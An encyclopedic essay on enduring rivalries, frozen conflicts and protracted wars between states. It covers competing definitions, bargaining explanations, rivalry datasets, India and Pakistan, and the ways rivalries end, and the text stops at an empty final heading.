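# Enduring rivalries and protracted conflict between actors unable to eliminate each other

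## What enduring rivalries, frozen conflicts and protracted wars are

An enduring rivalry is a relationship between two states that repeatedly threaten or fight each other over decades, without either winning outright or the two fully making peace. India and Pakistan are the standard example. Others are North and South Korea and, until the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union. Political scientists began to study such pairs as a distinct subject in the 1990s, largely because a small number of them account for a large share of the world's wars. A frozen conflict is one in which the war has stopped but the dispute behind it remains unsettled. A protracted conflict, in the general sense, is any hostility that lasts many years without a decisive outcome, whether between states or within one, as in a long civil war.

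### The cost of staying hostile

Rivals spend money on their militaries even in years when they don't fight. World military spending was $2,887 billion in 2025, or 2.5 per cent of global GDP, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). India spent $92.1 billion of that (NDTV 2026, citing SIPRI). India also arms against China, but its military budget is clearly linked to Pakistan's. According to The Tribune's report *India's military expenditure rose by 8.9% to USD 92.1 bln in 2025*, the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 pushed up India's spending, and Pakistan's rose by 11 per cent that year, to $11.9 billion.

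*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) set out the resulting puzzle in the form that most later work has adopted. If two states fight over a province and end up dividing it sixty-forty, they could have drawn the same line beforehand and spared the lives and the money. This holds even for a winner that gained more than it lost, because it would have done better still to make the same gain without fighting. A state's expectation of profit therefore does little to explain why it fought. An explanation has to identify what kept the two sides from a bargain that both would have preferred.

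Fearon was writing about how wars start. A long rivalry is, if anything, harder to explain, because the two sides have had decades to find the bargain and each has good evidence that it cannot win.

Part of the explanation may lie outside bargaining. Leaders may misjudge the burden of conflict, or benefit from hostility while soldiers and taxpayers bear that burden. Fearon set both possibilities aside for his argument, but granted that leaders' insulation from the burden matters a great deal in practice. There are signs of this in Transnistria, Abkhazia and South Ossetia, three breakaway territories of the former Soviet Union, where Smetana and Ludvík (2018), in *Between war and peace*, point to local groups with an economic or political interest in keeping the conflict as it is. Still, misjudgment and self-interest seem unlikely to explain every long rivalry.

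### Four definitions

Some researchers identify rivalries by counting militarized disputes, episodes in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. In the classic coding by Diehl and Goertz, whose *War and Peace in International Rivalry* (2000) grew out of perhaps the most widely used list of rivalries, two states are enduring rivals if they have had at least six such disputes over at least twenty years. A mobilization on the border counts even if nobody fires, and the quarrel can be about anything, including fairly minor things. Other researchers can easily check such a count, but anyone who uses it to ask whether rivalry causes disputes is using past disputes to predict later ones, which is close to a tautology. In *The New Rivalry Dataset* (2006), Klein, Goertz and Diehl dropped the separate "enduring" class and relied more on judgement about whether a series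 of disputes between two states was connected.

William Thompson, another political scientist, defined rivalry by how governments see each other. Two states are strategic rivals when each regards the other as a competitor, an enemy and a source of threats that could turn military, even if they have never fought. The United States and Haiti, for example, are rivals in the list that Klein and colleagues compiled, but not in the one that Thompson made with Michael Colaresi and Karen Rasler. Cox (2010), in *Why Enduring Rivalries Do—or Don't—End*, explains that those three left the pair out because they held that Washington occupied Haiti for reasons other than fear of it. A recent version of the definition, in the US Army War College article *Strategic Rivalries* (2026), adds that rivals must be in the same competitive league, each able to challenge the other, which partly implies that they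 are hard to eliminate.

The term protracted conflict is older. Edward Azar and colleagues, writing about the Middle East in 1978, used it to mean a long series of hostile dealings that occasionally breaks out into open war. Michael Brecher's narrower definition, from a research project on international crises, adds that the stakes are high, the conflict draws in whole societies and it has no distinguishable end point. More than two states can take part. Colaresi and Thompson (2002), in *Strategic Rivalries, Protracted Conflict, and Crisis Escalation*, compared protracted conflict with strategic rivalry and found that the two concepts overlap in their emphasis on history, serious clashes of goals and stakes that force might settle. They judged that rivalry had fewer limitations as a concept, though Thompson had developed it, which may have influenced their judgment.

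"Frozen conflict" began as a diplomats' phrase for unfinished wars in the former Soviet Union, and Smetana and Ludvík turned it into a general concept with four conditions. The conflict is international, although one side may be a breakaway territory that runs its own army and bureaucracy. It follows a war, which for their own dataset must have caused at least 1,000 battle deaths within twelve months. The core issues remain unresolved and prominent in domestic politics. Finally, there is no stable peace, which they define, following the economist Kenneth Boulding, as a situation where war is so unlikely that nobody takes it into account. Several scholars dislike the word "frozen" because it suggests that nothing changes. Smetana and Ludvík reply that relations in these conflicts normally thaw from time to time, toward negotiation or fighting, and then usually freeze again without a settlement.

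The concept a researcher chooses determines which conflicts the research includes. Thompson lists Armenia and Azerbaijan, which went to war over the Nagorno-Karabakh region in the early 1990s, as rivals, but the crisis project does not include their conflict among its protracted conflicts. The project does include the conflict between Russia and Georgia over Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which Thompson left out. Klein and colleagues include both pairs of states but exclude the separatist wars that began these conflicts, because they class them as civil wars.

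### India and Pakistan under each definition

The partition of British India created India and Pakistan in 1947, and they went to war almost immediately over Kashmir, which both still claim. They fought again in 1965, 1971 and 1999, and in May 2025 they attacked each other with combat aircraft, drones and missiles. The pair meets all four definitions, though on different grounds and from different dates.

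| Concept | What it requires | India and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Enduring rivalry | At least six militarized disputes over at least twenty years, on any issue | Qualify by the count, once enough disputes had piled up after 1947 |
| Strategic rivalry | Each side sees the other as competitor, threat and enemy; no violence needed | Qualify from about the time of independence |
| Protracted conflict (Brecher) | Sporadic violence, high stakes, whole societies drawn in, no clear end | Qualify, with Kashmir as the main stake |
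| Frozen conflict | A war at the start, core issues still open, no stable peace | Qualify from the ceasefire of 1949 |

If the two had armed and planned against each other since 1947 without a single confrontation, they would still be strategic rivals but would not fit any other row of the table. The Cold War comes close to this. Diehl and Goertz count the United States and the Soviet Union as enduring rivals because they threatened each other often enough, but their rivalry was never a frozen conflict because it did not begin with a war between them.

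The interpretation of the May 2025 fighting also differs from row to row. A researcher who counts disputes would record one more. On Smetana and Ludvík's account, it was a violent thaw, after which a conflict tends to freeze again, perhaps in a slightly different form. For Thompson, it changed rather little, because the two sides already saw each other as enemies.

### Why one side does not eliminate the other

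Eliminating an opponent means ending its existence as an organized actor able to continue the conflict. Ordinary defeat does not do this. India decisively beat Pakistan in 1971, and East Pakistan became the independent state of Bangladesh, but the rest of Pakistan continued the rivalry.

A state may leave its opponent in place because it lacks the means to eliminate it, because trying would be too damaging, or because an outside power would prevent it. The two sides may have different reasons. Pakistan, with about an eighth of India's military budget, has no prospect of conquering India. India might well win a long conventional war, but Pakistan had an estimated 170 nuclear warheads in January 2026 to India's 190, according to NDTV, citing SIPRI's yearbook. Nothing India could gain in Kashmir would be worth the loss of Delhi or Mumbai. The weapons have not stopped the fighting, however. Smetana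 and Ludvík invoke the stability-instability paradox, in which nuclear arms make all-out war too dangerous to start and so leave room for lower-level violence that each side expects the other to limit.

Outside protection matters most to small actors. Smetana and Ludvík cite Transnistria, a strip of Moldova that broke away in the early 1990s, as a party whose survival can depend on foreign backing, in this case from Russia. They say Russia managed the status quo in Nagorno-Karabakh so that neither talks nor fighting reached a conclusion.

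Any of these barriers can disappear. Nagorno-Karabakh was a textbook frozen conflict when Smetana and Ludvík published their article. But Azerbaijan had been rearming for years, which gave it the means to win a war in 2020. In September 2023 it seized the rest of the breakaway territory in about a day, and Russian peacekeepers did not intervene. The Armenian authorities there then dissolved their government.

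The cost of eliminating an opponent can also stop being an obstacle, because the expense of arming can favour war over a settlement. A state that deters an opponent has to keep paying for the necessary forces as long as the opponent exists, and Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that this spending may come to exceed the expected cost of a single attempt to remove the threat. Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) describes a feedback loop in which the more a state spends on deterrence, the less the status quo is worth to it, and the more reason its neighbour has to arm in turn. The expense of deterrence may have contributed to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, though it was at most one motive among several. The United States had left Saddam Hussein's government in place after the Gulf War of 1991 and contained it for twelve years before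 destroying it.

"Unable to eliminate" therefore describes a period that may be long, and the parties know it can end. A government that is safe today because its opponent is weak, deterred or restrained by a patron has to think about what happens when that changes.

### Commitment problems and private information

That worry lies behind one of the two main reasons Fearon gave for rational opponents' failure to settle. In a commitment problem, both sides would prefer a deal to conflict, but at least one cannot credibly promise to keep it once its power or incentives change. States have no court or police force above them to enforce their promises. Powell mentions the Golan Heights, which Israel captured from Syria in 1967, as an example of a prize that affects future bargaining power. Whoever holds the high ground is stronger in the next dispute. If Israel gave it back in return for peace,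 Syria would be better placed to demand more, and no earlier promise could take that advantage away. Even if the Syrian negotiators were sincere, Israel would still have to deal with their successors.

Private information is something one side knows about its own strength or resolve that the other cannot verify. Telling the other side does little to help, because everyone has a reason to exaggerate. A government that would fight for years over a border province says so, but so does one that would give way after a week, because it hopes for better terms. The opponent therefore learns little from the claim and may not offer enough to a government that really will fight.

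Private information looks like the weaker explanation for conflicts that last. Powell, drawing on Fearon's later work on civil wars, argues that after a few years of fighting each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do and how much it will endure, so ignorance can hardly explain why they keep fighting. Better information may even make war more likely. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which moved toward war as its leaders became surer of what Hitler wanted. Uncertainty probably matters more at the beginning of a rivalry, and perhaps again when a new leader or weapon makes old knowledge outdated.

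People often add that some things, such as a throne, cannot be shared. Fearon was doubtful, since states can usually compensate each other in some other way, take turns or even draw lots. Powell goes further and treats the indivisible prize as a commitment problem, because both sides might prefer drawing lots to going to war, but the loser could still fight afterwards.

### What kinds of evidence exist

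Datasets of disputes and rivalries cover about two centuries, and only they can show how common long rivalries are, how long they last and what tends to accompany their end. But researchers define rivalry differently, so their datasets differ too. Cox reports a comparison of six lists of rivalries, the longest with 290, in which only 23 cases appeared in all six. Cox also warns that changing the period under study can produce contradictory results.

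With a formal model, the researcher starts from assumptions about two rational opponents and derives what they would do. The researcher can prove this way that hostility can last even when neither side is stupid or malicious. The proof doesn't show that any actual government reasoned that way, and the assumptions may leave out the interesting part. Cox argues that neither of two well-known models of how rivalries wind down adequately explains why a government would decide to open negotiations or send a costly signal of good will.

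Researchers need case studies to establish motives and the order of events. Cox compares cases in pairs that share a state, which helps rule out many alternative explanations. One pair is Israel's rivalry with Egypt, which ended in a treaty, and its rivalry with Syria, which began at the same time but did not. The other is Peru's rivalry with Chile, which was settled, and its rivalry with Ecuador, which was not. Four rivalries are still very few, and a scholar who already knows how a rivalry ended can usually find a sequence of events that leads to that outcome.

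Experiments and surveys can change one thing at a time, such as whether a participant has just suffered an attack, and measure how far people then want to retaliate or compromise. This isolates causes better than archival research can. But most participants are private citizens with little at stake, so their answers are weak evidence of how a cabinet would decide whether to go to war.

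## What two centuries of data show about rivalries between states

### How researchers build the lists

Most statistics on rivalry are based on data from the Correlates of War, an academic project that catalogues militarized disputes between states from 1816 onward, including their dates and the level of force each side used. Diehl and Goertz sorted these disputes by pair of states and identified 1,166 rivalries between 1816 and 1992. Only 63 of them, about one in twenty, had enough disputes over a long enough period to count as enduring.

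*The Dynamics of International Rivalry* (Dreyer 2008) reviews several other rules for identifying rivalries. Diehl had earlier required only three disputes within fifteen years, and treated a rivalry as over after ten years without one. Gochman and Maoz required seven disputes, but set no limit on the time between them and had no rule for when a rivalry ended. Bennett counted a rivalry as ongoing until the two governments had settled or renounced their claims and then gone ten years without a dispute. Klein and colleagues went back to a minimum of three connected disputes and extended the series to 2001.

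Thompson's list, which identifies rivalries by how governments saw each other rather than by their disputes, has grown with each edition. *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* (Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, 2008) used 173 rivalries from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The next edition, *Strategic Rivalries, 1494-2010*, covered a longer period and had 197. The latest edition is in *Analyzing Strategic Rivalries in World Politics* (Thompson, Sakuwa and Suhas, 2022). Steven Miller's machine-readable copy, the *tss_rivalries dataset* (2025), has 264 entries running to 2020 and records whether each rivalry concerned position, territory, ideology or intervention. There are fewer pairs of states than entries because some pairs, such as Afghanistan and Iran, stopped being rivals and later started again.

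The lists have very little in common, and only 23 cases appear in all six that Cox compares. The number is small partly because six lists cannot share more cases than the shortest one contains. Even when two lists include the same pair of states, they often give different dates for the start and end of the rivalry, and Dreyer calls these differences drastic.

The rule used to define a rivalry affects nearly every general statement about rivalries. Under Bennett's rule, for example, a rivalry with an unsettled border continues through decades of quiet, while under Diehl's earlier rule it ends after ten quiet years. The average duration of rivalries therefore depends partly on the rule. Restricting the analysis to the 23 undisputed cases wouldn't help much, since these are presumably the most violent and best documented rivalries and so a poor guide to the others. The safest findings are those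 that hold up on lists built in different ways.

### How much war occurs inside rivalries

The finding that a few pairs of states do a great deal of the fighting seems to hold up. In a 1992 article, Goertz and Diehl compared enduring rivalries with isolated conflicts and with "proto-rivalries", which fall between the two. Over half of the wars between states since 1816 took place in enduring rivalries, as did a large portion of all militarized disputes. Pairs in the most extreme rivalries were nearly eight times more likely to go to war than pairs whose conflict was isolated. The figures in Diehl and Goertz's 2000 book are lower because they used a stricter definition and updated data. Using Thompson's quite different list of rivalries, Colaresi and colleagues also concluded that rivals are more likely to fight than other pairs.

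The eightfold figure can mislead because it compares whole relationships rather than single disputes. Suppose every dispute had the same 5 per cent chance of turning into a war. A pair of states with one dispute would have a 5 per cent chance of ever fighting a war, and a pair with ten disputes would have a 40 per cent chance. The second pair would be eight times as likely to fight, even though rivalry had not made any of its disputes more dangerous. These numbers are invented, but ten disputes is plausible for an enduring rivalry, which requires at least six.

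Selection bias affects findings about wars as well as disputes. Wars usually grow out of smaller clashes, so if researchers select pairs of states that clashed often, they will also find more wars among them. Colaresi and colleagues therefore prefer to identify rivals by what leaders believed, and then test separately whether those pairs fight more.

That is better but may not remove the problem entirely. A historian coding the 1930s knows that war broke out in 1939, and this may influence the coding. Governments preparing to fight also tend to describe each other as enemies, so a researcher may be measuring the same hostility twice, in speeches and in fighting.

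Another result in the 1992 article is harder to attribute to selection. Goertz and Diehl expected enduring rivals to account for a disproportionate number of territorial changes, but found that they did not. When territory did change hands between enduring rivals, however, the transfer was three times more likely to involve military conflict than in an isolated dispute. This compares individual transfers, so the number of disputes can't produce the result in the same way. Enduring rivals may quarrel over more valuable land, but it is at least as plausible that they have become worse at exchanging territory peacefully.

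### Does hostility settle at a level or build up?

Diehl and Goertz give one of the two main accounts of how rivalries develop. They borrowed the idea of "punctuated equilibrium" from evolutionary biology, where it means long periods of little change interrupted by short bursts of rapid change. In their view, a shock such as a world war helps to start a rivalry. Relations then "lock in" at the "basic rivalry level", the degree of hostility that is normal for that pair of states. The severity of disputes varies around this level, with no steady trend up or down. The rivalry typically ends with the help of another shock.

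The rival account is called the evolutionary model. Political scientists such as Paul Hensel and John Vasquez argue that rivalries develop through phases, in which each confrontation affects the next and war becomes most likely later on. Dreyer describes several ways this could happen. Once a government has come to see another state as an enemy, it interprets ambiguous or even friendly acts as threats. Governments also learn from crises in ways that lead them to start the next one from a tougher position. According to research by Russell Leng, a state that got its way by coercion tends to use coercion again, and a state that failed tends to try something more coercive the next time.

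If the evolutionary model is right, a mediator who prevents the second crisis also makes later ones less dangerous. If hostility instead becomes fixed early, preventing one crisis may have little effect on the next, and outsiders have the best opportunity to intervene near the start of the rivalry or after a major shock.

One way to test whether hostility builds up is to check whether each pair's disputes become more severe over time. Klein and colleagues found that most wars in rivalries occur at or near the outset. This supports Diehl and Goertz, since wars should come later if hostility has to build up first. However, the result depends partly on when a rivalry is considered to have begun. A list based on disputes dates a rivalry from its first clash, which almost guarantees that an early war falls near the start. On Thompson's list, the same rivalry may have begun years earlier, when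 the two governments first came to regard each other as enemies, and the war would then look like the result of a build-up.

Dreyer raises a different objection to punctuated equilibrium. If shocks start and end rivalries abruptly, it should be easy to date when rivalries begin and end. Yet researchers disagree widely about these dates, and Diehl and Goertz themselves admit that it is difficult to say what year a rivalry ended. The objection is fair, but it counts more against the claim that rivalries begin and end abruptly than against the claim that they are stable in between.

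The evolutionary model has a statistical problem of its own, because the risk of conflict can appear to rise with each dispute even if no pair of states changes. If half of all pairs are quarrelsome, with an 80 per cent chance of another dispute after each one, and half are placid, with a 20 per cent chance, then the average chance of a second dispute after the first is 50 per cent. Most pairs that have a second dispute are quarrelsome, so their average chance of a third is 68 per cent. Among pairs that have a third, the chance of a fourth is about 76 per cent. Each dispute seems to make the next more likely, but the average rises only because placid pairs drop out. To show a real effect, a researcher has to follow the same pairs over time or find some other way to separate the two kinds.

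Single cases tend to be ambiguous too. India and Pakistan went to war at the very beginning, as Klein and colleagues' result would suggest, and Colaresi and colleagues list crises or major mobilizations in 1950–51, 1965, 1987, 1990, 1999 and 2001. That sequence looks more like variation around a high but fairly constant level than a steady increase. On the other hand, Colaresi and colleagues mention the common view that Pakistan decided to develop nuclear weapons because of its defeat in 1971. If so, one war strongly affected every later crisis, which is the kind of connection the evolutionary model describes. Hostility could stay roughly stable while the means and the dangers change a great deal.

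### Territory

Whichever account is right, the two sides need something to be hostile about, and most often it is land. Using separately collected data on territorial claims, rivalries, disputes and wars, Rasler and Thompson (2006), in *Contested Territory, Strategic Rivalries and Conflict Escalation*, found that it was uncommon for two states to claim the same territory, clash over it and become rivals as a result. The claim and the rivalry often began at the same time, which fits an early lock-in better than a gradual descent.

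They also looked for the conditions that best predict disputes and war. The most dangerous combination was contested territory, a shared border and an existing rivalry. Its effect was strong and consistent after they accounted for the two states' political systems and whether either was a major power.

Peru and Ecuador show how a single stretch of land can keep a rivalry going. The Spanish empire had left the boundary between them vague, and both wanted access to the Amazon basin. Colaresi and colleagues describe a pattern common in South American border disputes, in which each side sent patrols and set up small posts in the contested area because a military presence seemed useful to its claim. Patrols sometimes ran into each other, and whether an incident grew depended on how quickly reinforcements could arrive and how far either government was inclined to press its claim. The crises of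 1981 and 1991 and the war of 1995, which killed between 500 and 1,500 people, all started with a military move into contested space.

Peru won a war against Ecuador in 1941 and believed that this had settled the border. Ecuadorians resented the coercion and disagreed. There is some sign of learning here too, since Ecuador's forces were better prepared in 1995 than in earlier encounters, and perhaps more willing to fight for that reason. But the two states kept repeating much the same confrontation over the same territory, and compromised only in the late 1990s.

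### Other issues, and what happens when they accumulate

Peru and Ecuador quarrelled only over territory, but many rivals are divided by several kinds of issue. For each year from 1816 to 2000, Dreyer coded which of four kinds divided the two sides in each of the 173 strategic rivalries: territory, position (competition for regional or global dominance), identity (ethnic, religious or racial differences) and ideology. Dreyer then estimated how each issue affected the chance that both states would display or use force against each other in a given year. Dreyer also made a separate estimate for "dissent conflict", in which a state supports its rival's domestic opponents, for example by arming rebels.

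| Issue in dispute | Share of rivalries affected | Yearly chance that both sides display or use force, without and with the issue | Yearly chance of support for the rival's domestic opponents, without and with the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | About two-thirds | 10% and 20% | 11% and 1% |
| Position | 44% | 13% and 19% | 6% and 1% |
| Identity | 20% | 14% and 29% | 2% and 29% |
| Ideology | 21% | 14% and 43% | 2% and 35% |

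Territory is the most common issue but, on these figures, not the most dangerous, contrary to much earlier research. The sample may explain some of the discrepancy. Dreyer compares rivals only with other rivals, so the comparison misses any harm a territorial claim does by turning two neighbours into rivals in the first place. The sample may also explain why Dreyer finds that a shared border makes no significant difference once the issues are in the model. Rasler and Thompson, who asked what predicts conflict more broadly, found that a border mattered in combination with the other two conditions. The measure of conflict also includes shows of force that nobody followed up, and an issue that produces many of these need not produce many wars.

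The last column matters for rivals that can't destroy each other. A government that objects to its rival's ideology or treatment of a minority may not need to defeat the rival's army, because the quarrel could end if a different government came to power. Backing the opposition is usually cheaper than war. South Africa supported rebel movements in Angola and Mozambique partly because both had socialist governments, while they and other neighbours supported the African National Congress against apartheid. Governments have much less reason to back a rival's opposition in a border dispute, since the rival's next government is likely to make the same claim. Dispute counts don't include such support, so they probably understate how hostile some rivals were in years when their armies didn't confront each other.

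Dreyer's main argument is that rivals become more likely to fight as the issues between them accumulate. The central example is China and Vietnam, which disputed their land border and the Paracel and Spratly Islands from 1973. By 1977 China had also begun to see Vietnam's involvement in Cambodia, and its alignment with the Soviet Union, as a threat to Chinese influence in the region. Vietnam had been involved in Cambodia before, but Chinese leaders took it more seriously now that they regarded Vietnam as an enemy. In 1978 China began to protest against the mistreatment of ethnic Chinese in Vietnam, and in 1979 the two countries went to war.

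Dreyer reports that, across all the rivalries, going from one issue to three raises the yearly chance of armed confrontation by 40.9 percentage points. This looks like a slip. With the other variables at their averages, the coefficients in the dissertation give a chance of about 12 per cent with one issue, 23 per cent with two and 41 per cent with three. That is an increase of about 29 points from one issue to three, which is still large. The combination of territory, position and identity has the highest estimated chance, at 88 per cent, but it covers only about half a dozen pairs, including India and Pakistan. This estimate is also hard to reconcile with the 41 per cent for three issues in general.

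Rivals also accumulate issues less often than the Chinese and Vietnamese case might suggest. Dreyer says that over half of rivalries involved more than one issue at some point, but the accompanying breakdown adds up to 46 per cent, compared with 29 per cent at the outset. So most of the rivalries that ever had several issues had them from the beginning, as Israel and Syria did. The mix of issues ever changed in only 22 per cent of rivalries. This stability seems to fit Diehl and Goertz's account rather better than the model Dreyer prefers, in which pressure builds up until it erupts.

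The issues also may not always cause the fighting. France and Germany, another of Dreyer's examples, at first competed for position in Europe. Their territorial dispute began when Germany took Alsace and part of Lorraine after winning the war of 1870–71. That dispute may well have made the next war more likely, but it was itself a result of the previous one. A correlation between the number of issues and the amount of fighting includes both effects, and Dreyer's model doesn't separate them.

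### The decline of rivalry since 1900

A list of rivalries includes only hostile pairs of states, so it cannot show how they compare with other pairs. In *Peace data*, Diehl, Goertz and Gallegos (2021) rate relationships between states on a five-level scale: severe rivalry, lesser rivalry, negative peace, warm peace and security community. Negative peace means only that there is no physical violence, a usage that Goertz, Diehl and colleagues (2023) trace to the peace researcher Johan Galtung. Members of a security community no longer consider war with each other possible. Between 1900 and 2015, the most notable changes were a decline in rivalries and an increase in security communities.

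The version of the series released in January 2025 runs to 2020. Our World in Data's *Number of country-pairs with 'severe rivalry' relationship* (2025) describes severe rivals as states that handle important unresolved issues with frequent and severe violence, hostile diplomacy and limited communication. Its prominent examples include the United States and the Soviet Union from 1948 to 1989. They never fought a war against each other, so the researchers must use a fair amount of judgement in deciding what counts as severe.

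Growth in the number of states makes trends in rivalry harder to interpret. Fifty states can form 1,225 pairs, and 195 states can form 18,915. In most of these pairs, the states are too far apart to have much to fight about. The share of pairs that are rivals can therefore fall substantially even if the number of rivalries does not.

Still, there are reasons to think the decline is real. Dreyer found that territorial disputes among rivals have become somewhat less common since the first half of the twentieth century, and suggests that this is because governments have gradually agreed on their borders. Rivalries often start over vague borders, like the one between Peru and Ecuador, and there are now fewer of them. Competition for position has also become rarer since the Second World War, as fewer states have been able to compete for dominance. But decolonization brought more conflicts over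 identity, and the Cold War brought more over ideology, although ideological conflicts receded after 1989.

The update ends before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025. The general decline is also a poor guide to how an existing rivalry will develop. India and Pakistan, for example, have been in the most hostile category since 1947, through every ceasefire and round of talks.

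## How rivalries and frozen conflicts end

Most rivalries end, though the one between India and Pakistan has not. *The politics of peace* (Clary, 2015) counts more than 100 strategic rivalries since the Second World War, 67 of which had ended by the time of writing.

### Counting the endings

*How Rivalries End* (Rasler, Thompson and Ganguly, 2013) gives the broadest count of outcomes, which Antulio Echevarria of the US Army War College summarizes in *Strategic Rivalries*. Of 139 rivalries since 1815, 76 ended in peaceful de-escalation, with both sides still able to compete. In 62, one side lost its capacity to compete. Echevarria attributes 48 of these to a decisive military defeat, or to an economic or political collapse that the long struggle brought on. In another 15, one state conceded the other's superiority and withdrew to avoid a war.

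These figures are off by one case. The 48 and 15 add up to 63, which fits the total of 139 but not the subtotal. A month later, Echevarria (2026), in *What is Strategic Rivalry?*, gave 14 withdrawals instead of 15, which fits the subtotal but leaves only 138 rivalries. The split is about 55 to 45 either way.

Echevarria compares these odds to a coin toss and concludes that the United States needs a strategy to knock its rivals out of the competition. An average over two centuries is weak support for that conclusion. *Understanding Contemporary Interstate Rivalries* (Oh, 2013) examines the 23 rivalries that appear in all six main lists. Eleven endings came between 1898 and 1955, eight of them with a major change in the two sides' relative power. Eight more came between 1972 and 2004, and only the end of the Soviet-American rivalry involved such a change. The sample is small, but it suggests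 that peaceful endings have become much more common than the overall average implies.

Rivalries that end through collapse are not always easy to distinguish from those that end through de-escalation. Echevarria cites the Soviet Union as an example of collapse, but some researchers date the end of its rivalry with the United States to 1989, two years before the Soviet state dissolved. If they are right, the rivalry de-escalated before the state collapsed. A state can also lose the capacity to compete without being eliminated, as Spain did when the United States defeated it in 1898.

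### Three routes out of a frozen conflict

A list of conflicts that ended cannot show how often conflicts end, because it leaves out the ongoing ones. Klosek, Bahenský and colleagues (2021) included both in *Frozen conflicts in world politics* and identified 42 frozen conflicts between 1946 and 2011. More than half were still open in 2011, according to their online table, *The Frozen Conflict Dataset*.

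| Outcome by 2011 | Between two states | Between a state and a breakaway territory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful thaw | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Violent thaw | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Withering | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Still open | 12 | 11 | 23 |

Smetana and Ludvík, who also worked on the dataset, proposed the three routes. In a peaceful thaw, the two sides negotiate, often with outside help, and the conflict ends if they resolve the core issues, as Egypt and Israel did in the late 1970s. In a violent thaw, one side tries to settle the matter by force. This ends the conflict only if the loser is defeated so badly that it gives up or ceases to exist.

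Withering happens without anyone trying to resolve the conflict, when some other development makes the disputed issue matter less. It can be slow, as when a natural resource loses its value, or sudden, as when the world wars redrew Europe's borders and made some older territorial quarrels irrelevant. Smetana and Ludvík cite research that finds slow withering in Transnistria, where local elites increasingly trade with the European Union while still depending on Russia.

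Many of the 19 endings are not independent, so they provide less evidence than 19 separate cases would. The 2003 invasion of Iraq accounts for five, which the table divides among all three routes: a violent thaw for the United States and Britain, withering for Kuwait and the Iraqi Kurds, and a peaceful thaw for Iran. It seems odd to call the Iranian case peaceful when a foreign army had just removed Iraq's government. Another four are China's reconciliations with its opponents from the Korean War: Britain, Thailand, the United States and South Korea. If each of these groups counts as one ending, only 12 remain, which is too few to say much about the relative frequency of the three routes.

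### Shocks

Diehl and Goertz's punctuated-equilibrium model implies that a rivalry usually needs a political shock to end. A world war, for example, can ruin one rival, replace its government or give both rivals a more urgent enemy.

Oh's dates allow a rough test of whether shocks help end rivalries. Eight of the eleven endings between 1898 and 1955 fell during a world war or in the ten years after one. But these periods cover 32 of the 58 years, so about six endings would have fallen in them by chance. Few historians would deny that the Second World War did much to end the rivalry between France and Germany. The general claim is harder to establish, because shocks are common and their effects can take years to appear.

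The evidence that the end of the Cold War helped end other conflicts is mixed. Oh sees no clear link between it and the end of any rivalry except the Soviet-American one, and the two Koreas remained rivals throughout. The table of frozen conflicts suggests otherwise, since China made peace with Vietnam in 1991 and with South Korea in 1992, as Moscow was withdrawing its support from Vietnam and North Korea. Neither pair is among Oh's 23 rivalries.

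Shocks can also fail to end a rivalry, even when they seem large enough. Pakistan lost half its population when Bangladesh broke away in the war of 1971, and the defeat discredited its army. Ganguly (2016) argues in *Terminating the Interminable* that the defeat gave President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto a good opportunity to reduce the army's role in politics and reconcile with India. Bhutto negotiated the return of 90,000 prisoners of war in 1972 and repeated Pakistan's commitment not to use force over Kashmir. But he then used the army to suppress a rebellion in the province of Baluchistan, began a secret nuclear weapons programme and lost power in a coup in 1977.

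The next major crisis with India did not come until 1987. Ganguly attributes the calm to Pakistan's military weakness, not reconciliation. Bennett (1997), in *Measuring Rivalry Termination, 1816-1992*, warns against mistaking a quiet period like this one for the end of a rivalry.

### Change at home

In *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998), Bennett compared the main explanations for why rivalries end, using 63 enduring rivalries. The statistical model estimates a hazard rate, which is roughly the chance that an ongoing rivalry will end in the coming year. Bennett found that domestic politics and the importance of the disputed issue were the most likely causes of an ending. The results for shocks and security concerns depended on how Bennett measured them.

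The hazard rate also rose as rivalries got older. In Bennett's model, the hazard at age *t* is proportional to *t* raised to the power *p* − 1. If *p* is 1, age makes no difference. If *p* is 2, a rivalry is twice as likely to end in its fortieth year as in its twentieth. A rising hazard is surprising if hostility hardens with time. It is also surprising because the easiest rivalries to settle should end first, making the hazard appear to fall. However, the model allows only a steady rise, a steady fall or no change, so it could not detect, for example, rivalries that become harder to end for thirty years and easier after that.

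Cox argues that a government reconsiders a rivalry when it has failed both abroad and at home, because the double failure weakens the hawks. After Egypt's defeat by Israel in 1967, President Nasser was able to remove hardliners who opposed any negotiation. Israel showed little interest in negotiating until the war of 1973. It won that war, but only after the Arab armies had done unexpectedly well, and several years of economic trouble began at about the same time. Cox regards such failures as necessary but not sufficient. Ecuador, for example, softened its position toward Peru in the 1920s after a diplomatic setback and a revolution, but Peru had already obtained much of the land it wanted through a deal with Colombia and had little reason to respond.

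Clary gives a similar explanation but puts more weight on money. An economic crisis gives a leader a reason to stop paying for a rivalry, and the leader can do so if the government has no veto players, meaning people or institutions that can block a change of policy. Clary found that rivalries were more than three times as likely to end when both conditions held, but the base rate is low. If about 100 rivalries lasted thirty years on average and 67 of them ended, a rivalry had about a 2 per cent chance of ending in any given year, and three times that is still under 7 per cent.

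Clary's theory seems to imply that strong leaders, even autocrats, are better able to make peace. Kristina Mani, whose work Ganguly summarizes, seems to reach the opposite conclusion from Latin American cases, where new democratic governments sought better relations with rivals partly to weaken their own armed forces. The two accounts may be compatible, because in both, peace becomes possible once the army or other hardliners can no longer block it. Either a dictator's purge or a transition to democracy might achieve this.

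### New expectations and common enemies

Rasler and colleagues compared successful and failed attempts at de-escalation, 32 in all, across ten conflicts. In the successful ones, a shock disrupted established policy, and at least one side came to see the other as less of a threat or competitor. Conciliatory signals then received a positive response, and both sides kept up the effort. The last two conditions partly describe what making peace involves, so it is not very surprising that they accompany success. The change in how one side sees the other is more informative. It did not occur in Pakistan after 1971, when the country was too weak to fight for Kashmir but still wanted it.

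A common enemy can end a rivalry quickly. The United States and China improved relations in 1972 largely because both had come to fear the Soviet Union more than each other. But the rivalry may resume once the common enemy is gone. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and Echevarria dates the renewed Chinese-American rivalry to a crisis over Taiwan in 1996.

### The hurting stalemate

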